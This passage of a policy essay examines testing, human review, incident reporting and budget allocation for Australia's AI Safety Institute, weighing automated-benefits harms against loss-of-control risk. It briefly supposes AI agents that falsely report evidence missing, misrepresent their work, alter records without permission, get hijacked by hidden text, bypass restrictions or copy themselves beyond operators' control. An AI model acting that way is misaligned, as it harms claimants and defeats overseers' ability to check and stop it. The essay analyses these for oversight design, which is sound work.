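Evaluators test a system in the setting where it is used by giving it the agency's own instructions and typical cases, under the conditions the agency's staff work in. They compare its answers with those that experienced people have reached independently, then change minor details of the set-up to see whether the system's answers stay the same.

Yorke's experiment shows why an accuracy score is not enough. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British parliament into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy, measured against human coders, stayed between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent. Yet 24.3 per cent of the questions got different labels depending on the set-up. Even when she ran the same set-up five times, 5.4 per cent of the labels changed at least once.

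The set-up also affected how many answers people would have to review. Yorke applied a rule that would send an answer to a human reviewer if the model's score fell below 0.99. Depending on the set-up, this rule flagged between 0.9 and 41 per cent of the answers. For 100,000 disability claims, that would mean between 900 and 41,000 reviews. At 15 minutes each, 900 reviews would take 225 hours, or about six weeks for one official, while 41,000 would take more than 10,000 hours. Some of the variation came from how Yorke extracted the scores, so other systems may vary less. An agency would still want to know what share of answers its own system would flag before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

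Parliamentary questions are very different from disability claims, and GPT-4o is no longer a frontier model. Trials with an agency's own kind of staff and cases are more informative. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles of a chatbot that helps caseworkers with benefit rules. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, but they tended to use it less over time, which a one-day test would not have shown.

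This kind of testing can miss rare misbehaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one case in 50,000, a test on 1,000 cases has about a 2 per cent chance of including such a case. Testing can also miss an agency's misreading of the law. Robodebt's software would have passed any test of whether it averaged income as instructed, so evaluators have to base their reference answers on the law, not the agency's specification.

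### What human review can and cannot catch

Both groups rely on people to catch mistakes. Harm-focused critics want an official to look at a claimant's circumstances before an agency cuts her benefit, and safety researchers want someone to notice and stop a system that departs from its instructions.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made with no human involvement, and others required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defined it precisely.

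Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty systems look safe and shift the blame from the managers who chose the systems to the staff who use them, creating a moral crumple zone.

His evidence includes cases of people trusting algorithms too much and of people wrongly overriding them. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several parts of the United States, judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's advice did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust bad advice more.

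Later experiments support much of this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some got advice from a fair AI system, which ignored gender and nationality, and others from a biased one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Although the researchers told participants that relying on the biased system could lead them to discriminate, participants were just as likely to follow its advice as the fair system's.

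A supporting citation can make wrong advice harder to reject. According to *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted 77 per cent of correct recommendations, up from 34 per cent, but resisted only 35 per cent of incorrect ones, down from 92 per cent. A benefits agent that attaches a page reference to every recommendation could have the same effect on officials.

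Mistakes also matter more when staff would have been right without help. In one experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles answered 49 per cent of questions about benefits correctly on their own. Suggestions from a chatbot that was right at least 96 per cent of the time raised their accuracy by 27 percentage points. But on the easy questions, wrong suggestions cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds.

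Part of the problem is that correcting an AI system takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Agencies can easily create this incentive by accident. An interviewee in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) said that caseworkers who disagree with Avola, a decision-support tool, may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. If disagreeing takes much more work than agreeing, a busy caseworker will probably disagree less often than she should.

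But people do not always defer to machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In experiments, people assessing teachers followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. So an agency that trains its reviewers only to distrust computers may miss their other biases.

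### When review works

A reviewer can improve on a system only if she can tell which of its answers are wrong. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a medical system that is right 90 per cent of the time and doctors who are right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an official and a screening tool have the same accuracy, their mistakes are unrelated, and every claim is simply valid or invalid. Out of 1,000 claims:

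- they disagree on 260
- the tool is right on 180 of those
- the official is right on the other 80

If she overrides the tool whenever they disagree, the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 800. She does better than the tool alone only if her overrides include more of the 80 cases where she is right than of the 180 where the tool is right. That is hard if she has the same information as the tool.

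A social worker may well have information that a risk score lacks. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) with a US child protection service, where teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could see a risk score based on past child welfare records for some families, chosen at random. They also had the caller's current allegation, which the score did not include.

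Giving workers access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent without increasing the number of investigations. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the score together did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical. The score seems to have helped by directing workers' attention to changes in a family's circumstances. The workers did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

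This is strong evidence that human review can work. But these workers met in teams of about five, discussed each family and had real discretion. An official who approves 200 files a day has none of those advantages.

Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use in writing, show evidence that any human review works, and get approval after public scrutiny. The agency could test this review by mixing fictional claims that contain known mistakes with real ones. If officials caught only 35 of 100 planted mistakes, the agency could expect them to miss about 1,300 of the 2,000 false reports of missing evidence in the earlier example, provided the real mistakes were equally hard to spot. It would then need a better check or a different tool.

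AI agents are harder to oversee because their mistakes may take effect before anyone looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the usual models of oversight assume that a person receives a classifier's output. An agent may already have changed a record or sent a letter. An agency could let an agent read files and draft documents freely, but require an official's approval before it stops a payment. That would protect claimants and limit the damage from a misaligned agent, as long as the agent can't bypass the restriction.

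### Tools for checking capable systems

Safety researchers often want to give reviewers technical help, such as a second model that searches for mistakes or a pair of models that argue for opposite answers. Officials will probably need this kind of help, since nobody can read every step an agent takes while processing 100,000 claims.

Help from a language model does not always make people more accurate. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved towards a model's guess after interacting with the model, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Those who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the model's guess was wrong. Those who saw no such arguments were right 69 per cent of the time, less often than the model on its own.

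A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with each other and disagreed with the human coders on 191 questions, about 16 per cent of the total. All eight used GPT-4o, so a model from another company might do better, but an agency should test this before relying on one.

Sometimes a simple tool can find the mistakes. An ordinary program could list every claim in which the agent reported evidence as missing without opening the file. It would have caught all 2,000 false reports without anyone needing to understand how the model works. But the officials who receive the list also need the authority to reopen the claims. Green's critique is therefore compatible with the case for better tools, since it concerns whether officials can act on the mistakes those tools find.

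### Incident reporting

Under an incident reporting scheme, organisations tell a central body when a system does something harmful or unexpected, and that body looks for patterns and warns others. The scheme is most useful for rare faults. Suppose an agent invents a medical record in one claim in 10,000. An agency with 5,000 claims a year will see this about once every two years and may dismiss it as a glitch. If 20 such agencies use the same agent and report what they see, the central body will get about ten reports a year.

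The scheme should also cover near misses. The social worker who caught the wrong summary prevented any harm, but another council might use the same software with a less careful reader.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI incident reporting reduces harm. In the Medicare case, a short deadline would have made OpenAI notify the government weeks earlier, but it would not have helped the company detect the entry sooner.

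A reporting duty would not have stopped Robodebt either, because organisations do not report something as an incident when they consider it a success. A reporting scheme for public agencies should therefore accept reports from claimants and their lawyers, and count a tribunal's rejection of an automated method as an incident. Reporting helps prevent a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and someone acts on them in time.

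### Impact assessments and public registers

An impact assessment makes an agency consider the dangers before it launches a system. Canada's directive requires agencies to complete a questionnaire, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system gets. At the higher levels, a person has to make the final decision. Evidence on human review suggests this safeguard may be weaker than it sounds.

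Another weakness is that the agency answers the questions itself. The officials who left income averaging out of Robodebt's cabinet proposal might have left it out of a questionnaire too. Specific questions would make evasion harder. The questionnaire could require an agency to attach the legal advice on its method and list everything an AI agent can do without approval. The legal advice would mainly help claimants, while the list would also help anyone worried about loss of control.

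A public register of automated systems can help a safety institute as well as citizens, because the institute can use it to act on its own findings. If evaluators find that hidden text in a document can hijack a particular model, a register that names the model behind each system would show which agencies to warn.

Registers are less informative about how people work with the systems. Avola's entry emphasises that caseworkers make the final decision, but the interviewee in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which they decide. An agency could add how many files each official reviews per day, how often officials disagree with the system, and how many planted mistakes they catch.

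Current rules rarely require this much. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents and found that they call for testing and oversight but do not consistently require organisations to report on answers that change between runs, mistakes that several set-ups share, or how outputs reach human reviewers. Registers also miss systems that governments keep secret, models that companies use only internally, and attackers' plans.

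### Where the overlap ends

A director could easily describe almost any project as serving both aims. A simple check is to ask what problem the project could uncover for each kind of risk. Comparing an AI agent's reports with the log of its actions could uncover both wrongly refused claims and a model that misrepresents its work. Studying whether a fraud score is biased against migrants is well worth doing, but it would probably reveal nothing about loss of control.

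Tests for biological misuse do very little to protect people who claim benefits. A model could refuse every dangerous request about pathogens and still wrongly report that a claimant's medical file is missing.

An AI agent's good behaviour in a benefits office is also weak evidence of how it would behave in more dangerous settings. An agent that can only read claims and draft letters has few chances to attack a computer network or copy itself. To find out whether the same model would do so if it could, evaluators have to give it harder tasks and more freedom in a contained environment.

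The right to appeal has the opposite limitation. It works when a person knows about a decision, can wait for a hearing and can get back what she lost. If an AI system has copied itself to computers its operators do not control, a tribunal can order them to shut it down, but they may be unable to comply.

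## Dividing a small institute's budget and checking what is left out

Australia's AI Safety Institute has about A$29.9 million for its first four years, or roughly A$7.5 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson reports a budget of A$3.5 million for the first year, 2025–26, which leaves an average of A$8.8 million for each of the next three. From 2029–30 the institute is to get A$7.9 million a year, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026).

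The table compares this with three other countries, using Dudley-Nicholson's figures for Britain and Canada and Weatherall's for Singapore. The last column is based on an assumed cost of A$250,000 a year per specialist, including computing and overheads.

| Country | Yearly budget | Per resident | Specialists it would pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A$120 million | A$1.70 | 480 |
| Singapore | A$11 million | A$1.80 | 44 |
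| Canada | A$10 million | A$0.24 | 40 |
| Australia | A$7.5 million | A$0.27 | 30 |

Even the British budget is small compared with the industry's. Weatherall notes that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, or more than US$2 million an hour.

In November 2026 the Australian government expanded its institute's job to include independent safety assessments of AI models, and the planned regulator will be able to penalise companies that do not allow them, according to Information Age. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Coverage of the announcement mentions no extra money for the institute.

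### A worked allocation

Apart from the budget, the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the institute has 30 people. Six run the test computers, handle incident reports and answer questions from the rest of government, which leaves 24. A serious test of frontier models takes four person-years to design and run, for example eight people for six months. Examining an agency's formula or risk score takes two person-years. Examining an AI agent that an agency uses takes four, because the staff must test both the model and the way officials work with it.

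| Plan | Core staff | Frontier team | Agency team | Work completed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier plan | 6 (A$1.5m) | 24 (A$6m) | None | 6 frontier tests |
| Agency plan | 6 (A$1.5m) | None | 24 (A$6m) | 12 formulas or risk scores |
| Split plan | 14 (A$3.5m) | 8 (A$2m) | 8 (A$2m) | 2 frontier tests, 4 formulas or risk scores, 2 AI agents in agencies |

In the split plan, the eight extra core staff examine the AI agents. The example overstates how much testing 30 people could do, because only one of the four teams in the department's design for the real institute does hands-on testing. The other three watch for new risks, advise agencies and manage relations with regulators.

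Much of the work under the frontier plan would overlap with what British, American and private evaluators already do. Britain and Australia have also agreed to share information about AI capabilities and testing methods and to do joint research, according to Charlton and Ayres in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*. An Australian team would add more by choosing subjects that its partners neglect. It could also check their results. It would give Australia some protection if a partner lost access to new models, as the British institute did in September, although the White House could delay Australian tests as well as British ones.

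Six tests a year might not even cover the new assessment job. If three companies each release four frontier models a year and each model needs its own test, the institute has 12 to assess and can test only six. The government should pay for these assessments separately, perhaps by charging the companies.

The frontier plan would leave agencies' systems to other bodies, none of which has the specific job of inspecting them. Rules do exist, and Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, count at least 21 mandatory or nearly mandatory state and federal policies on government use of AI. Agencies are also adopting AI quickly. According to Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, the federal public service now has a central AI portal, a service-wide licence for Microsoft Copilot and a chief AI officer in every department.

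The agency plan would address that gap, and no foreign partner will inspect Australian welfare software. But an agency could refuse to give the institute access, whereas it usually has to give an auditor-general what they ask for. Many of the 12 systems would also be simple enough for a lawyer to check with a spreadsheet.

Sometimes the main problem is the policy behind the software. *The Algorithms Too Few People Are Talking About* (Toh, 2024) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's home care needs with an algorithm, and cut the weekly maximum from 56 hours to 46. After legal challenges, the state told officials to check the algorithm's assessments, but arbitrary cuts continued because the aim was still to save money. An evaluator could have made the algorithm more accurate without restoring the ten hours of care.

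Under the agency plan, Australia would depend on companies and foreign institutes to tell it what frontier models can do. The institute also couldn't do the assessments the government promised in November.

For an institute of this size, the split plan is the best of the three, mainly because it includes staff who examine AI agents in agencies. Foreign evaluators have no access to those systems, few auditors have the skills, and the work can reduce both kinds of risk. The eight frontier specialists should mostly adapt and check their partners' tests. AISI, the British institute, spent five months on its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost only about US$2,000 at the median price. If AISI lent Australia a copy of the network, a small team could afford to test every new model on it.

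Under this split, eight people may be too few to do either job well. If so, the institute should keep the core and close whichever team's work someone else could take over. It should also hire the core's 14 people first. They would cost A$3.5 million, the same as the real institute's budget for 2025–26.

Most systems would still go unexamined, since at six a year the institute would need almost 17 years to examine 100. If the government funded a separate inspectorate for agency systems with another A$7.5 million a year, the institute would have much less need to choose between catastrophic risk and harm from automated decisions. The second Robodebt settlement could reach A$548.5 million, enough to fund that inspectorate for 73 years.

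### If the institute were much larger

With A$120 million a year and the same costs, an institute could employ 480 people. If it put 48 of them on agency systems, that team would be bigger than the whole Australian institute. It could examine 24 formulas or risk scores a year, leaving 432 people for everything else.

Early access to models is a reason to put most of the other staff on frontier work. An evaluator who finds a flaw before release can get the company to fix it for every user, while one who finds it two months later may only confirm what others already know. A large institute with early access should therefore spend a greater share of its budget on frontier testing than a small one without it. The large institute can still keep a useful agency team, so a lack of money need not have forced Britain to remove bias from AISI's remit in 2025.

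Kate Chaney wants Australia to spend A$100 million a year on its institute, enough for 400 people in this example. She argues that the money would let the institute work directly with developers and help shape international standards. Its teams would also no longer be too small. But companies might still refuse to give it early access, and it would need years to spend the money well because it would have to recruit several hundred staff.

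### Does attention to one risk displace the other?

Many harm-focused critics fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention and money away from people who are already being harmed, which is a broader concern than how one institute divides its staff. The argument became prominent around Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which concentrated on frontier models.

In *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh argued that frontier risk already had rich backers and plenty of press coverage, and that governments should be a counterweight. He pointed out that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main charitable funds for European groups working on AI and society spent about €2 million. These figures are good evidence that companies can outspend civil society, but weaker evidence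 that catastrophic risk has rich backers, because technology companies lobby on many subjects and often want less regulation.

Marsh wanted the new institutes to keep testing models. He thought the companies' agreement to let governments test their models could help officials assess high-risk uses such as welfare. But he also wanted the institutes to hire people who could examine social and environmental effects, the treatment of workers and the collection of data.

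Others made the same complaint about the public debate. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the Lords did not think catastrophe could be ruled out, and they noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

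Governments were neglecting harm from automated decisions long before ministers talked about losing control of AI. Toh contrasted the British prime minister's warning that humanity could lose control of AI with the government's benefit system, Universal Credit, whose algorithm often miscalculated people's income and left families hungry or in debt. But Universal Credit began in 2013, ten years before the summit, and Robodebt ended three years before ChatGPT came out. The summit could still have prolonged the neglect.

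*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether supporters of the distraction argument have shown the cause and effect it depends on. One version of the argument is that talk of extinction produces hype and investment, which then distract people from present harm. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment and also made people worry about where AI was heading.

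### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024. All the participants were American except for 1,500 British people in May. Some read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like those in the *New York Times*.

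Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be. Unsurprisingly, the existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. For the distraction argument, the important result is what those headlines did to people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group:

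| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If worry about catastrophe crowded out other worries, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, the fall of 0.42 in May, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. A rough calculation from the June figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a large drop in concern is unlikely. The only result in the table that clearly passed the corrected test was the rise of 0.18 in February. In June, participants in all the groups thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential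 ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because participants read five headlines once, and years of news coverage might affect them differently. Participants could also rate every worry highly, whereas an official with 24 specialists cannot assign all of them to both jobs. She may also respond more to her minister or to a call from a company than to public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the study more carefully, as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

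### What happens inside institutions

An institute with a fixed budget can easily calculate how much one kind of work displaces another. In the worked example, each frontier test uses money that could fund two examinations of agency systems. Displacement is harder to detect across a whole government, because ministers can fund both kinds of work or neither.

Australian ministers have clearly treated AI companies as a more urgent problem than automated decisions in their own agencies. The prime minister announced a regulator for AI companies 48 days after he disclosed the Medicare incident. Agencies still have no consistent legal framework for automated decisions, more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission reported. But a government can act against a foreign company that has embarrassed it much more easily than it can restrict its own departments, so it might have delayed the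 framework just as long if nobody had ever mentioned loss of control.

Britain is closer to a real case of displacement, since no other body clearly took over the work on bias that AISI lost in 2025. But the government's reason was a focus on security, which includes crime as well as catastrophe, so fear of extinction can't fully explain the change.

A count of what the institutes have produced, by topic, would be better evidence than either story, but nobody seems to have published one. It should include staff time as well as publications, because otherwise a two-page blog post on bias would count as much as a simulated network that took five months to build.

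### Signs that the division has gone wrong

An institute can have a broad remit and still work mostly on one kind of risk. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers that the institute would help ensure "no risks or harms are overlooked". If its annual report showed that 28 of its 30 people worked on frontier models, the institute would not be doing that, however many harms its website listed. The director should then either move some staff to the other harms or tell ministers that another body needs to cover them.

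It would also be a bad sign if an institute had never tested a system in use at an agency. By the end of 2027 it should be able to name at least one that it has tested. If it can't, it should publish how many requests it made and how many were refused, so that outsiders can tell whether it never asked or the agencies turned it down. If it made ten requests and all were refused, that would be a strong argument for giving someone the legal power to require tests.

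The Medicare incident shows that an event may not clearly fall within any one body's remit. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* examined the government's response. It found that procedures for malicious cyberattacks were well designed and tested, but were not designed to identify and handle a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

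New bodies will not necessarily make it clear who is in charge. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* reports that in July the government also announced an AI office to coordinate regulation, so there will soon be another organisation that might be responsible. A cheap way to find out who is in charge is to tell every relevant body, as an exercise, that a contractor's AI agent has changed 3,000 welfare records, and ask each one separately who leads the response. If their answers differ, the response to a real incident will go badly.

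Agencies may also ignore test results. Suppose the institute sends agencies 20 findings in a year and gets no reply to 15 of them. Most of its work may then have protected nobody. Each finding should go to a named official who has 30 days to act on it or explain in writing why not. One of the institute's four teams already tracks what regulators and agencies do about risks, so it could publish how many findings were acted on, declined or left unanswered.

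The last sign is a plan that stays the same whatever happens. If an institute's work plan did not change after AISI's hacking results of 2026, it might still be right, since the institute could have expected those results, but the director should be able to explain why it didn't need to change.

### When to review the choice

The institute should publish a short review every June, starting in 2027. By then agencies will have had six months under the new Privacy Act rule that makes them disclose their automated decisions, and the reviewers can use those disclosures to list the systems nobody has examined. A fuller review should follow by December 2028, in time to influence the 2029 budget and before the A$7.9 million a year begins.

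Some events are too important to leave until the next June:

| Event | What the review should settle |
|---|---|
| A model passes a test that evaluators had expected to last much longer | Whether frontier staff need a harder test or should move to defences |
| The institute or a close partner loses access to a leading company's models for more than two weeks | Whether to switch staff to open models or agency work |
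| An AI agent enters or alters a government system without permission | Who led the response, and whether the institute should have known sooner |
| A court, tribunal or auditor rejects an automated method that affects more than 1,000 people | Whether other agencies use the same method, and who will check |
| Another body takes on a risk or gives one up | Which of the institute's staff can move, and what now has no owner |

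Four of these five events happened between September and early December 2026, counting the Medicare disclosure and the announcement of the regulator. Four full reviews in about three months would have left a small institute little time for other work. A triggered review should therefore take two people no more than two weeks, combine events that happen close together, and end with a written decision on whether anyone changes jobs.

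Somebody outside the institute should read these reviews, because a director has little reason to publicize her own bad choices. Parliament's joint committee on AI is a natural candidate, though it would need technical advisers. Toby Walsh, the AI researcher, wrote in October that it was "disappointing" that the committee had not put harder questions to OpenAI's Jason Kwon. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared before the committee two weeks later, the deputy chair demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions himself.
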